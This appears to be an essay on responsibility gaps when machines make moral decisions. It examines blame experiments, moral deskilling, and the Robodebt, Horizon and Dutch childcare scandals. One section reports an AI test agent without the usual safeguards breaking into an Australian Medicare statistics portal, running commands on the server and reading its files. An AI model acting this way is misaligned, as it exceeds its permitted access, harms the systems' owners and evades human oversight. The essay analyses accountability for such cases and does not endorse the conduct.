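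Expectations of machines also vary by setting. According to earlier research that Carro and Lagnado review, people tend to blame automated cars more than the humans involved, but they judged people and AI about equally in a healthcare study. In a story about farming, a robot got less blame than a person or a company for the same decision. When robots faced a moral dilemma and did not choose the option with the best overall results, people blamed them more than they blamed humans, perhaps because they expect a machine to calculate which option is best. People may also be less likely to suspect a machine of bad faith. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) report that people prefer AI to humans for enforcing existing moral rules because they think it has no ulterior motives.

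An operator can't rely on any of this to keep its staff careful. Observers might hold the ambulance supervisor more responsible because her colleague was a machine, while she felt less responsible because the machine had left her nothing to decide. They would then blame her even though she hadn't felt the responsibility that might have made her check the rankings.

### Small stakes and short tasks

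Participants in the drone experiment made ten decisions, whereas the supervisor makes 1,900 in a shift. After three years of approving rankings, nearly all of them sensible, she might no longer feel that she was deciding anything. Or she might have become so familiar with the system that she felt personally responsible for its mistakes. The researchers observed people for one short session and did not follow them as habits formed, so these experiments can't show which is more likely, or whether years of relying on the rankings would weaken her own moral judgement.

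The stakes were small even when the money was real, and a person risks little by accepting responsibility for an unfair split of £4. After forty deaths, the supervisor could face prosecution, so she would have a strong motive to say that the machine had decided. She might also feel terrible guilt, whatever her lawyer advised, like the blameless lorry driver in Bernard Williams's story.

In most of the tasks, the advice also wasn't explicitly about right and wrong. The drone software classified actions as safe or unsafe, and the loan team applied the bank's rules. The selfish and generous advice in the punishment experiment came closer to moral advice, but the evaluators did not read its wording, so they couldn't tell whether it appealed to morality or to self-interest. Leib and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment in which advice from ChatGPT strongly influenced whether people thought it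 right to sacrifice one person to save five. This shows that such advice can change people's moral judgements, but it doesn't show whether people feel less responsible for acting on them.

The difference between a prediction and a moral judgement could matter in ambulance dispatch. If software predicts which caller is most likely to die without help, the supervisor still has to decide whether that caller should go first. If it ranks callers by who morally ought to get help first, it has already made that judgement. Researchers could test whether this affects how responsible people feel by giving two groups of dispatchers the same rankings in a simulation. They would tell one group that the rankings were predictions and the other that they were moral judgements, then ask both how responsible they felt after a simulated patient died.

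## Would a society that relies on machine judgement stop asking who is responsible?

The experiments on blame were short, but a society would take years to lose the habit of asking who is responsible for harm, and it could lose the habit without anyone deciding to give it up. One argument for expecting such a decline is as follows.

1. Holding people responsible takes skill and habit. Someone has to notice that a harm may also have been a wrong, find out who was involved, and tell a good excuse from a bad one.
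2. People lose skills and habits that they don't use.
3. When machines make more of the moral judgements, people have fewer occasions to use their own.
4. Institutions come to accept "the system decided" as an answer, so people who do ask get nowhere.
5. People therefore ask who is responsible less often.

Few would dispute that blaming people fairly takes skill, but the evidence for the other claims is uneven. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) collected 937 papers on how screens, phones and AI might harm people's thinking. Some describe how users who get a machine's advice by default may stop judging for themselves and shift responsibility onto the system. Those on whether moral skill itself fades are mostly conceptual papers and narrative reviews, which argue that it could but don't measure whether it does.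 The review mentions one classroom study, without full random assignment, that found a modest link between AI and students' development.

Žnidarič and colleagues looked only for harmful effects and did not grade the quality of the studies they reviewed. Only 21 of the 584 empirical papers were about AI, and those relied heavily on self-reports. Another reason for caution is that earlier work cited in the review found fears of "digital dementia" from older technologies vastly overstated.

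Some officials have deferred to faulty systems for years, as the cases in the next section show. But not everyone accepts "the system decided" as an excuse. In the experiment by Leib and colleagues, people punished selfishness about as much when a machine had recommended it as when a person had.

Researchers could test the conclusion directly by counting complaints, appeals and inquiries over the years and comparing them with an independent estimate of the number of serious errors. A fall in complaints alone would prove little, because the machines might be making fewer mistakes.

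### Moral deskilling

Workers often lose a craft once a machine does it for them. In 2015 the philosopher Shannon Vallor argued that the same could happen to moral judgement, and called this "moral deskilling". People learn to judge well through repeated practice in suitable conditions, and they need this skill even when they hold a firm principle. A dispatcher who believes she should send help where it will do the most good still has to notice when a caller is playing down his symptoms.

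In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai compare the loss of moral skill with the way satellite navigation can weaken people's sense of direction. A driver might accept that weakening in exchange for a more useful skill. They follow Vallor in thinking that nothing could make up for losing moral skill in the same way, because moral skill is part of being a good person and not just a means to something else.

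Pilots face a similar risk. According to Brian Patrick Green, director of technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, an autopilot could technically handle a whole flight, but airlines and pilots leave takeoff and landing to people. Those parts take the most skill, and a pilot who had lost that skill could not take over in an emergency. An ambulance service could copy the airlines by automating the easy rankings and leaving the hard ones to its staff. An understaffed service might be tempted to automate the hard ones instead, since they take the longest.

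Green accepts that losing skills is partly a good thing. Most people in rich countries could not run a subsistence farm, and this leaves them free to do other work. But he worries that if moral skill became as rare as farming skill, very few people would notice when the machines were wrong.

Vallor is mainly concerned with how people make moral decisions, though, and people can hold others responsible for decisions they could not have made themselves, just as diners who can't cook still send back a bad meal. Deskilling might make people worse at assigning blame long before it made them stop, because people who have never made a certain kind of decision may be worse at judging excuses for it. For example, someone who has never had to choose between two emergency calls can't easily tell whether a dispatcher who chose wrongly was careless or unlucky.

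### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that outsourcing some decisions to a machine is wrong even if the machine always reaches the same verdict as a human expert. Moral outsourcing means letting a machine settle a moral question that someone had a duty to settle herself. Susienka's examples are judges, doctors and citizens, whose roles give them duties to particular people.

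Suppose a judge reads out a life sentence that a program has calculated. Even if the sentence is correct and everyone knows who would be to blame for a mistake, Susienka would object that nobody has considered what it will do to this defendant's life and endorsed it as right for him. She calls considering and endorsing a sentence in this way "bearing the moral weight", and thinks people deserve it simply because they are human moral agents. In her view, a machine can't bear that weight for the judge because it lacks self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability.

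Susienka thinks people also lose something when they hand over decisions. A judge who sentences people under a harsh law sees what it does to them, and so has reason to ask whether it should change. Citizens need similar involvement. Drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, Susienka argues that democracy suffers when people lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for their society, which could happen if software worked out their preferences from data and acted for them. This is only a prediction, but it suggests that people might stop asking who is responsible because they no longer think it could be them.

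Susienka mentions a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, which leads her to ask how trust between people fell so low. A poll about a hypothetical change is weak evidence, but it suggests that many people don't think lawmaking must be reserved for humans.

Her argument supports giving each case more attention, and putting a human in charge doesn't guarantee that. A judge who gets through sixty cases in a morning bears little weight for any of them, and the ambulance supervisor can't think about a caller's life in 15 seconds. Susienka sees part of this problem. She doubts that having a person sign off a machine's output is enough, because the pressure to agree with it would make overrides rare. If she is right, a city that wanted people to bear the weight would have to give each of them far fewer cases and pay for the extra staff.

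Some people would also give up this kind of respect for a better result. A patient might prefer the ranking most likely to save her life over one made by a doctor who felt the full weight of the decision. Susienka accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people who have suffered from biased judges may want an AI judge. She concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should discuss which ones.

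### Advisers that ask questions

Landes and colleagues think machine advisers could also train people's moral judgement if designers stopped building them as authorities. A man can tell his friend that it is raining, or he can point at the window so that she sees it for herself. She learns the same fact either way, but her knowledge depends on his word only in the first case.

The difference hardly matters for the weather, but it matters more in ethics, because someone who has relied only on a machine's judgement that an act is wrong may be unable to explain why, or to recognise the same wrong in an unfamiliar situation. If the machine breaks down, she is no better at moral decisions than before she started using it. Landes and colleagues have the same worry about advisers that apply values the user has entered, since she may feel that she did all the necessary thinking when she set it up.

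They prefer the "Socratic" adviser that Lara and Deckers proposed in 2020, which questions its users. Instead of telling a diner to order the vegan pizza, it might ask why she would choose the pizza over the steak. The education research that Žnidarič and colleagues review offers some support for this approach. Generative AI can help students think critically when they use it reflectively and with guidance, but unstructured use tends to make them accept its answers.

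Landes and colleagues also mention that professional players of the board game Go improved after observing how AI plays. This is encouraging, but Go players can find out whether a new strategy works by seeing whether it wins games. Someone who changes her mind about eating meat has no such test, and may not be able to tell whether the adviser improved her judgement or merely changed it.

A Socratic adviser would work only if users took its questions seriously and didn't treat them as disguised orders. Many would probably prefer a quick answer, since careful moral thought is tiring and can be uncomfortable. The ambulance supervisor would have no time for questions during a shift. The city could still use the adviser in training, to review rankings that supervisors had approved and ask what they would say to the caller who came second. This training would not affect the agents that lend out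 ambulances without asking anyone.

### Still wanting someone to punish

People might also react to harm by machines with too much blame. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues as follows.

1. When an agent causes harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment for it, either that agent or whoever is responsible for it.
2. As robots do more, they will cause more of the harm.
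3. People will therefore want to punish the robots, or their makers.
4. Robots don't deserve punishment, and their makers will often deserve little or none.
5. So people will want to punish someone and find nobody who deserves it.

Danaher calls this mismatch between the punishment people want and the punishment anyone deserves a "retribution gap". It can exist even if the sceptics about responsibility gaps are right, because people may still want to punish someone when everyone who deserves punishment has received it.

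The psychological claim has fairly good support. Danaher cites evidence that all human societies punish, that people in experiments pay to punish those who break a group's rules, and that they match the punishment to how blameworthy the person is, even if they say they favour deterrence. The claim about robots could hold even if robots were safer than people at every task, because they could still cause more harm in total as they took on more tasks.

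Money would not close this gap, because many victims will also want someone to blame. Danaher points out that after the 2008 financial crisis, people found penalties for banks insufficient and called for individual bankers to be punished.

One reply is that people could take out their anger on the robot, as Basil Fawlty does in the BBC comedy *Fawlty Towers* when he thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. Danaher objects that people who did this would only be tricking themselves, and that companies would have an incentive to build machines that attract blame that would otherwise fall on them.

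Another suggestion is to make senior managers answer for their robots as military commanders answer for their troops. Managers would know the rule in advance, which would make punishing them fairer. But Danaher cites the case of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. The Allies executed him for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. A rule that strict may punish people who don't deserve it, and a more lenient one may leave the gap open.

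Danaher expects the gap to encourage scapegoating. It may also weaken trust in the law and lead some people to take revenge themselves. After a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020), Kraaijeveld tries to debunk the intuitions behind the retribution gap by showing that they come from a source that gives us no reason to trust them. If he succeeds, people ought to stop looking for a culprit after a blameless accident, but they may well keep looking.

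Danaher's argument is a serious objection to the prediction that people will stop asking who is responsible. But people can want to punish someone without trying to find out who deserves it. If an inquiry blames the ambulance supervisor and then closes, it satisfies the public's anger and ends the search for who was responsible. Unfair blame can therefore be part of how a society stops asking that question.

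The kind of harm probably matters too, and people seem most likely to stop asking who is responsible when those affected can't trace their loss to its cause. Forty deaths in one district during a heatwave would make people furious. If ambulances across the city arrived four minutes late for a year, as many people might die without anyone getting angry, because no family could tell that the delay had killed their relative.

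People's wish to punish may also change. Danaher notes that critics of the psychological research think culture shapes intuitions about punishment, so people who grow up with machines might care less about finding a culprit. He sees this as an opportunity for those who would rather reduce harm than punish anyone. The change would be an improvement if people still wanted to know what went wrong and who should fix it.

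### When it may be better that nobody is to blame

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are worth having. He calls a choice tragic when a person faces moral obligations she can't reconcile, so that whatever she does leaves something wrong. A doctor with time to save only one of two patients, aged 50 and 80, may choose as well as anyone could and still feel that she failed the patient she didn't save.

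Danaher explains this feeling with an idea from Bernard Williams, who thought moral conflicts were more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs, because the obligation a person doesn't act on does not disappear. A man who thinks he married on a Friday drops that belief when he learns the date was a Saturday. But if he picks a holiday in Aruba over a summer in New York, he may go on wishing he had gone to New York.

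Some philosophers reply that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so the doctor never had a duty to save both patients. Others think she can choose between them by comparing how many years of healthy life each would gain. Danaher answers that moral values differ in kind and that one person can't replace another. He adds that even if he is wrong, people who are unsure about this will still feel the conflict.

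People cope with tragic choices in three ways. They can persuade themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, which is comfortable but dishonest. They can make the choice themselves and accept responsibility, which builds character but exposes them to guilt and harsh blame for a decision that had no right answer. Or they can pass the choice and its burden to someone else, as two farmers might ask an arbitrator to divide a field. Danaher's example is the moderators who watch traumatising material for social media companies so that users don't have to.

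Today's machines feel no distress, so giving them a tragic choice could remove the burden instead of moving it. This works only if people don't hold the person who delegated the choice responsible for the result, which is why Danaher wants society to accept the gap in responsibility. He limits the proposal to tragic choices and reliable systems, and says that people must keep enough decisions for themselves to maintain their moral agency.

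Ezio Di Nucci argues that delegating does not reduce responsibility at all. On his view, if hospital managers let a machine divide their budget, they are as responsible for the division as if they had made it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to use an arbitrator can be blameless even if the arbitrator's ruling is not. He also thinks that if the choice was truly tragic, blaming the managers would often have been unfair in the first place. The second reply is stronger, but it only works if the choice really was tragic.

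### One ventilator, two patients

A hospital has one ventilator left and two patients who need it. If the patients are alike in every way that matters, a coin toss would work as well as a machine, and Danaher agrees that lotteries are sometimes the right answer. He sees more use for machines when there are many considerations to weigh. But if one patient is 50 and the other is 80, a machine has to give some weight, or none, to age and expected years of life. The people who set that weight, or chose the data the machine learned it from, have already made much of the tragic choice for every later patient.

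That still spares the doctor, who can honestly tell the family that the decision was not hers. This helps her if she would otherwise spend years feeling guilty about something she could not have done better. Sparing people guilt is a weaker reason to excuse those who chose the rule, because they had time to consult others and nobody was dying in front of them.

Somebody may also be to blame for the shortage. If a hospital cut its order for ventilators despite warnings, someone is to blame for the fact that doctors must choose which patient gets one. The choice is just as tragic if no one could have prepared for the number of patients, but then nobody is to blame for having to make it. Likewise, choosing which of two callers gets a district's last ambulance may be tragic, but the district could have avoided that choice by not lending out its other ambulances during a heatwave.

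It therefore matters who decides which choices count as tragic. Danaher accepts that people could dodge responsibility by calling an ordinary choice tragic, and wants open discussion before anyone delegates a choice to a machine. Managers who bought the system shouldn't have the final say, since certifying a choice as tragic would give them an excuse. An outside body that included patients would have less to gain. It would need the power to reconsider its decisions, because a choice that is unavoidable during a pandemic may be avoidable a year later.

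Such a body would need to see how the system weighs patients' claims. Danaher argues that for tragic choices it may sometimes be better to build a system that does not make this clear. This is the weakest part of his case, because nobody could tell whether an opaque system was choosing between equal claims or putting patients from poor districts last.

The hospital could free the doctor from blame without hiding the reasons for the decision. Someone could still explain the rule to the family and acknowledge that their father's life mattered as much as the life the hospital saved. This would give them the kind of answer Kiener thinks people deserve after a harm that no one is to blame for. It would meet only part of Susienka's demand, since no one would have made the decision with their father in mind.

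### Rule by nobody

In *On Violence* (1970), Hannah Arendt described bureaucracy as rule by nobody, a system of offices so intricate that no person in it can be held responsible. She argued that if tyranny is government that doesn't have to account for itself, rule by nobody is the most tyrannical kind, because it leaves no one who can be asked to answer for what is done. She also thought it helped cause the unrest of her time, because people could not work out whom to oppose. This unrest fits Danaher's prediction of misplaced anger better than it fits the idea that people would quietly lose interest in who is responsible.

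The bureaucracy that Hannah Arendt called rule by "nobody" was made up of people who could refuse an order, and a court could later ask them why they had gone along. Arendt, who reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, insisted that a defendant is a person and not a cog in a machine. When software replaces a clerk, nobody is left in the clerk's position to put on trial. Officials and engineers remain, but they are fewer and may never meet the people their system affects.

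A machine's output can also make it harder to see that anyone made a choice. A clerk who says "I don't make the rules" admits that somebody does, whereas a score on a screen looks more like a measurement. Susienka argues that the distance between the people who design a system and those who see its results creates an illusion of objectivity. If a woman turned down for a loan thinks her score is just a fact about her, she has no reason to ask who decided what would count towards it.

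Machines could also make part of Arendt's problem easier to solve. Engineers can correct every later decision by changing a program once, whereas a bureaucracy may run on unwritten habits that vary from clerk to clerk. But residents would still need an official with a duty to answer them. If a woman whose mother died in the heatwave rang the city to ask who had left the district without ambulances, the person who took the call might not know where to transfer her. After enough such calls, people might stop ringing, and officials could wrongly assume they were satisfied.

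## What happened when automated systems harmed many people?

Australia's welfare department, the British Post Office and the Dutch tax authority each used an automated system while wrongly accusing thousands of people of owing or stealing money. Official inquiries have since examined all three cases. The systems were simple. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared two sets of income figures and did some division. The Post Office's Horizon was accounting software. The Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to choose which childcare claims its staff should check. None of these systems was an autonomous agent or gave moral advice, and engineers could in principle have explained what each one did. The cases therefore show how institutions lose track of responsibility even when the machine is easy to understand, but they can't show whether learning machines create responsibility gaps.

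### Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the income that people on benefits declared with what their employers told the tax office. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, an automated system spread the employer's total evenly over the period the employer gave, which could be a whole year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost her job, and lived on benefits from January to June. The system could treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, including the thirteen in which she earned nothing, and the department could demand some of her benefits back.

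The department already knew that such mismatches proved little. Its officers used to check about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand, asking employers for details where necessary. Under Robodebt, the government planned to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years with as little human involvement as possible. Staff deliberately left their division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, according to the overview by the royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but the debts went back up to five years.

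In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said that the law would need to change, but by 3 March the proposal for Cabinet said that no new law was necessary. The proposal did not mention averaging, and it falsely claimed that the way the department assessed income would stay the same. Holmes did not find it credible that anyone closely involved believed the plan had changed.

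Critics were loudly attacking the scheme by the end of 2016, but the government kept averaging incomes until November 2019, when it also conceded in the Federal Court that one woman's debt was invalid. Holmes found that four oversight bodies, including the Ombudsman and the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, had done nothing to hinder the scheme. Some tribunal members had ruled against debts calculated by averaging in individual cases, but the tribunal did not publish those rulings. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that the tribunal's successor publish significant rulings.

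The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) estimates that the scheme had about 450,000 victims. Some of them took their own lives.

Three official processes then examined who should be held responsible for it. Holmes reported in July 2023 and, in a sealed chapter, referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission. The commission at first declined to investigate. After hundreds of complaints, its inspector found that the commissioner had committed misconduct by not fully removing himself from that decision, as The Conversation's *In failing to probe Robodebt, Australia’s anti-corruption body fell at the first* recounts. The investigation began in April 2025.

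The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, names two officials who engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled another department during work on the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission referred neither for prosecution, because it did not have enough admissible evidence. Key admissions made during its own investigation could not be used in a criminal court. Even the inquiry best able to find out what people did may therefore have difficulty getting them punished.

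The commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who approved the plan as a minister and later became prime minister. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), Holmes had referred him for knowingly allowing Cabinet to be misled, while the commission attributed his failure to spot the misleading advice to departmental shortcomings. Holmes and the commission disagreed about what Morrison knew and did, and better philosophy would not settle that disagreement.

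The Australian Public Service Commission found in September 2024 that 12 people had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. It named two former heads of the Department of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, but could not sanction either because both had left. Only four of the other ten still worked in the public service. Investigators recommended reprimands, fines and demotions for those four, one of whom retired before the penalty took effect. The commissioner kept the ten anonymous, partly so that people who had moved on would not lose their present jobs over conduct that would not have got them dismissed from their old ones. This may well be fair to the ten officials, but people who got false debts cannot learn who they were.

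Robodebt victims have received compensation but little explanation. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records about A$112 million paid in 2022 and a further A$475 million that the Federal Court approved in June 2026. Victims who want an individual assessment may wait until at least mid-2028. The government funds the compensation, so the public is paying for what officials did. The scheme took A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning. She told reporters that the lack of consequences was disappointing but not surprising.

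### Horizon

Self-employed subpostmasters run most British post offices, and the Post Office treated them as liable for missing money. From 1999 it made them use Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Horizon sometimes reported shortfalls that did not exist. Subpostmasters who rang for help often heard that nobody else had the problem. Many made up the difference from their savings. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, and the Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

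Someone accused of theft had to show that the computer might be wrong, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that could have shown it. In 2013, a barrister advising the Post Office warned that an expert witness for the prosecution had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The people whose convictions this might have affected did not learn of the advice until 2020.

*Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009, and one of them, Alan Bates, helped found a campaign group that year. Eventually 555 people sued. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal cleared 39 people in April 2021. A television drama about Bates made the case a national scandal in January 2024, and within five months Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of convictions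 at once.

The public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It found that some Post Office and Fujitsu employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could produce false figures, while the Post Office kept insisting it was accurate. Williams counted about 10,000 people eligible for compensation and thought the scandal might have driven at least 13 people to suicide. He left the detailed question of blame for a later volume. Paula Vennells, who ran the Post Office from 2012 to 2019, had lost an honour, but the police had charged nobody more than 25 years after Horizon's introduction.

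### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance. For well over a decade, until 2019, the tax authority demanded a whole year's benefit back from parents who had made small mistakes or could not prove they had paid their own share. Debts of tens of thousands of euros were common, and officials treated many of these parents as fraudsters.

Software played a smaller part here than in the other two cases. From 2013, a model scored claims for risk, and staff examined those with high scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that it was discriminatory for the model to consider whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen. But a human fraud team picked out the best-known group of victims, some 300 families who used the same childminding agency. People also decided to apply the repayment rule harshly. A better model would have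 spared some families a check, but the rule would have been no fairer to the rest.

In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote a memo saying that the authority had treated those families unlawfully and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it, and the public learned of it only in 2020. The national ombudsman also criticised the families' treatment in 2017. Reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament kept pressing until a parliamentary committee held hearings.

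The committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), appeared in December 2020. It criticised ministers, the tax authority, the parliament that had passed the law and the judges who had upheld the harsh reading of it. The government resigned the next month. Its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election that followed and stayed in office until 2024. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The committee had found so many people and institutions responsible that no one person had to bear much of the blame. This case fits Kiener's worry about too many people being responsible for a harm better than Matthias's worry about too few.

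By 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. By then, Palmen had become the junior minister in charge of compensating them.

| | Robodebt | Horizon | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the system did** | Averaged income and raised debts | Kept branch accounts, with false shortfalls | Scored claims for staff to check |
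| **People harmed** | About 450,000 | About 10,000 eligible for compensation; more than 900 convicted | More than 40,000 parents recognised |
| **Time until a major official finding of fault** | About 8 years (2015–2023) | About 20 years (1999–2019) | Roughly 15 years (to 2020) |
| **Who was at fault, according to officials or courts** | Ministers and senior officials; later, two officials for corruption | The Post Office, and bugs in Fujitsu's software | Ministers, the tax authority, parliament and the courts |
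| **Consequences for individuals** | Minor sanctions for a few serving staff; no prosecutions from the corruption inquiry | One former chief executive lost an honour; no charges by July 2025 | The cabinet resigned; its leader returned |
| **Consequences for institutions** | Total cost above A$2.4 billion | More than £1 billion in compensation by mid-2025 | Large compensation bill; fines from the data protection authority |
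| **Latest position** | Referrals closed in March 2026; payments continue | Police inquiry open in July 2025 | Compensation still under way in 2025 |

### An AI agent in the Medicare portal

An incident in June 2026 involved a real AI agent and did far less damage. In an internal test, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked some of the safeguards that the company's public models have. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then went to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

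Most of what followed can be dated from emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament. The table relies on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* for these messages, and on Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) for the public announcement.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal (still 18 June in California) |
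| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public, and OpenAI responds |
| October | OpenAI answers questions before a parliamentary committee |

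OpenAI took about four weeks after recording the incident to tell the government, and it sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia noticed the email a day and a half later. The agency's head of information security wrote on 18 September that he would ask OpenAI not to publicise the breach unless both sides agreed. The portal had been offline for three days by then, which weakened the security reason for keeping quiet.

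At the October hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded that the company should have told those affected much sooner, but said it had wanted to understand the facts first. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites. The government was still considering whether the Medicare breach had broken the law. It was also considering making it mandatory to report such incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

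Kwon's admissions were mainly about the delay. They do not establish who decided to give an agent without the usual safeguards access to the internet, or whether that person should have expected it to break into a website. OpenAI's explanation that its models "took actions we did not intend" answers neither question. The agent's break-in came about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so the company could not yet have learned from that attack. An investigator would need to know what earlier tests had shown.

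### Who knew, and when

Some people were responsible for the harm in the three older cases. They knew that something was wrong, or had every reason to find out, and could have acted. Each organisation had received a lawyer's warning years before the public saw it: in 2014 in Australia, in 2013 at the Post Office and in 2017 at the Dutch tax authority. The warnings did not cover everything that was wrong, but they make it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. These cases offer plenty of support for Königs, who attributes harm from AI to reckless or malicious people.

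Horizon comes closest to a failure to trace responsibility, because subpostmasters could not get the evidence that would have cleared them, though it existed and people who had it withheld it. The main difficulty with Robodebt now is enforcement. Investigators have established a good deal about who did what, but the consequences are still slight because people retired, the rules protected their names or a court could not use what they had admitted. The Dutch case combines weak enforcement with the problem of many hands.

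In all three cases, the institutions also blamed the victims. They treated a subpostmaster with a shortfall as a thief, a parent with a missing receipt as a fraudster, and an Australian who could not find a five-year-old payslip as someone who had misreported her income. This is different from a society that stops asking who is to blame. The accused had to spend years proving their innocence before anyone would listen to a complaint about the system. Many also believed they were the only ones accused, which made it harder to see that the fault was not theirs.

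The victims did most to change this, supported by lawyers, journalists and a few politicians. Courts helped in Britain and Australia once people could afford to bring a case. In the Netherlands, where the courts had upheld the tax authority's approach for years, reporters and members of parliament did more. The big inquiries established who had known what, but only after it was clear that the systems had harmed people.

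These cases are a biased sample, because a scandal that nobody uncovered would not have an inquiry. They show that people will spend twenty years trying to establish who was responsible when an institution has ruined them. They provide little evidence about harm that its victims can't see.

The Medicare breach was that kind of harm until OpenAI reported it. No Australian had complained, and the government's systems had not flagged it. OpenAI found the breach only because it reviewed billions of agent runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Someone was responsible for the agent all along, but nobody outside OpenAI knew there had been a breach to ask about. During Robodebt, by contrast, front-line staff objected to what they saw, but their managers did not listen.

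## Does putting a named person in charge solve the problem?

One remedy is to require that every autonomous system have a named person who answers for it, as a ship has a captain. After the Medicare breach, Australians learned which company had run the agent, but not who had decided to run it without the usual safeguards. If that person's name had to be on record, people harmed by a system would know whom to ask, and the person would have a reason to worry about the system before anyone got hurt.

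Naming a person in charge is easy, but it can solve the problem only if that person has enough control and knowledge to answer for what the system does. The ambulance service in the heatwave case already had a supervisor who approved every ranking, but she had no say in the trades that left a district without ambulances.

### What counts as control

In the 2010s, campaigners against autonomous weapons began to demand "meaningful human control" over them, without defining it exactly. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it in 2018, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) restates them. Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and would have behaved differently if those reasons had been different. Tracing means that at least one person who designs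 or operates the system is in a position to be morally responsible for it. She must understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for it.

A system can meet both conditions without anyone controlling it by hand. An ordinary lift can do so because it goes where passengers ask, stops if someone is standing in the doorway, and has an engineer who understands it and knows she must answer for it.

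A system can respond to some reasons and miss others. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give the example of a self-driving car that brakes and gives way perfectly but ignores its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Company B's agents similarly responded to each request for a vehicle but not to the reason for having an ambulance service, which is that help should be available wherever someone falls ill.

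Herman Veluwenkamp, whose work Baum and colleagues discuss, argues that a system should track the reasons people ought to act on, not just those that move its operator. This rules out an ambulance system that serves a manager's wish for a good average response time. But Veluwenkamp acknowledges that if everyone has a reason to save lives, a machine that responds to that reason could be under anybody's control or nobody's. Tracking may therefore make a system safer without identifying who is responsible for it, which makes the tracing condition especially important.

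Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, thinks philosophers worry too much about whether anyone deserves blame, since a person with only partial, indirect control can still deserve it. On this view, the more urgent problem is that people who work with these systems don't experience the results as their own. Automation can act as a "moral buffer", the engineer Mary Cummings's term for the psychological distance it lets people put between themselves and their actions. If this is right, entering a name in a register achieves little by itself. A controller who first learns at the inquiry that she was answerable for the agents would fail the tracing condition, however well she understood the software.

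### Fifteen seconds for each approval

The supervisor approves 1,900 rankings in an eight-hour shift. If she properly examined only one in twenty, for five minutes each, those 95 checks would take 475 minutes and leave her five minutes for the other 1,805. If she stopped for four minutes to question one ranking, another 16 would be waiting when she finished, including some for people who couldn't breathe.

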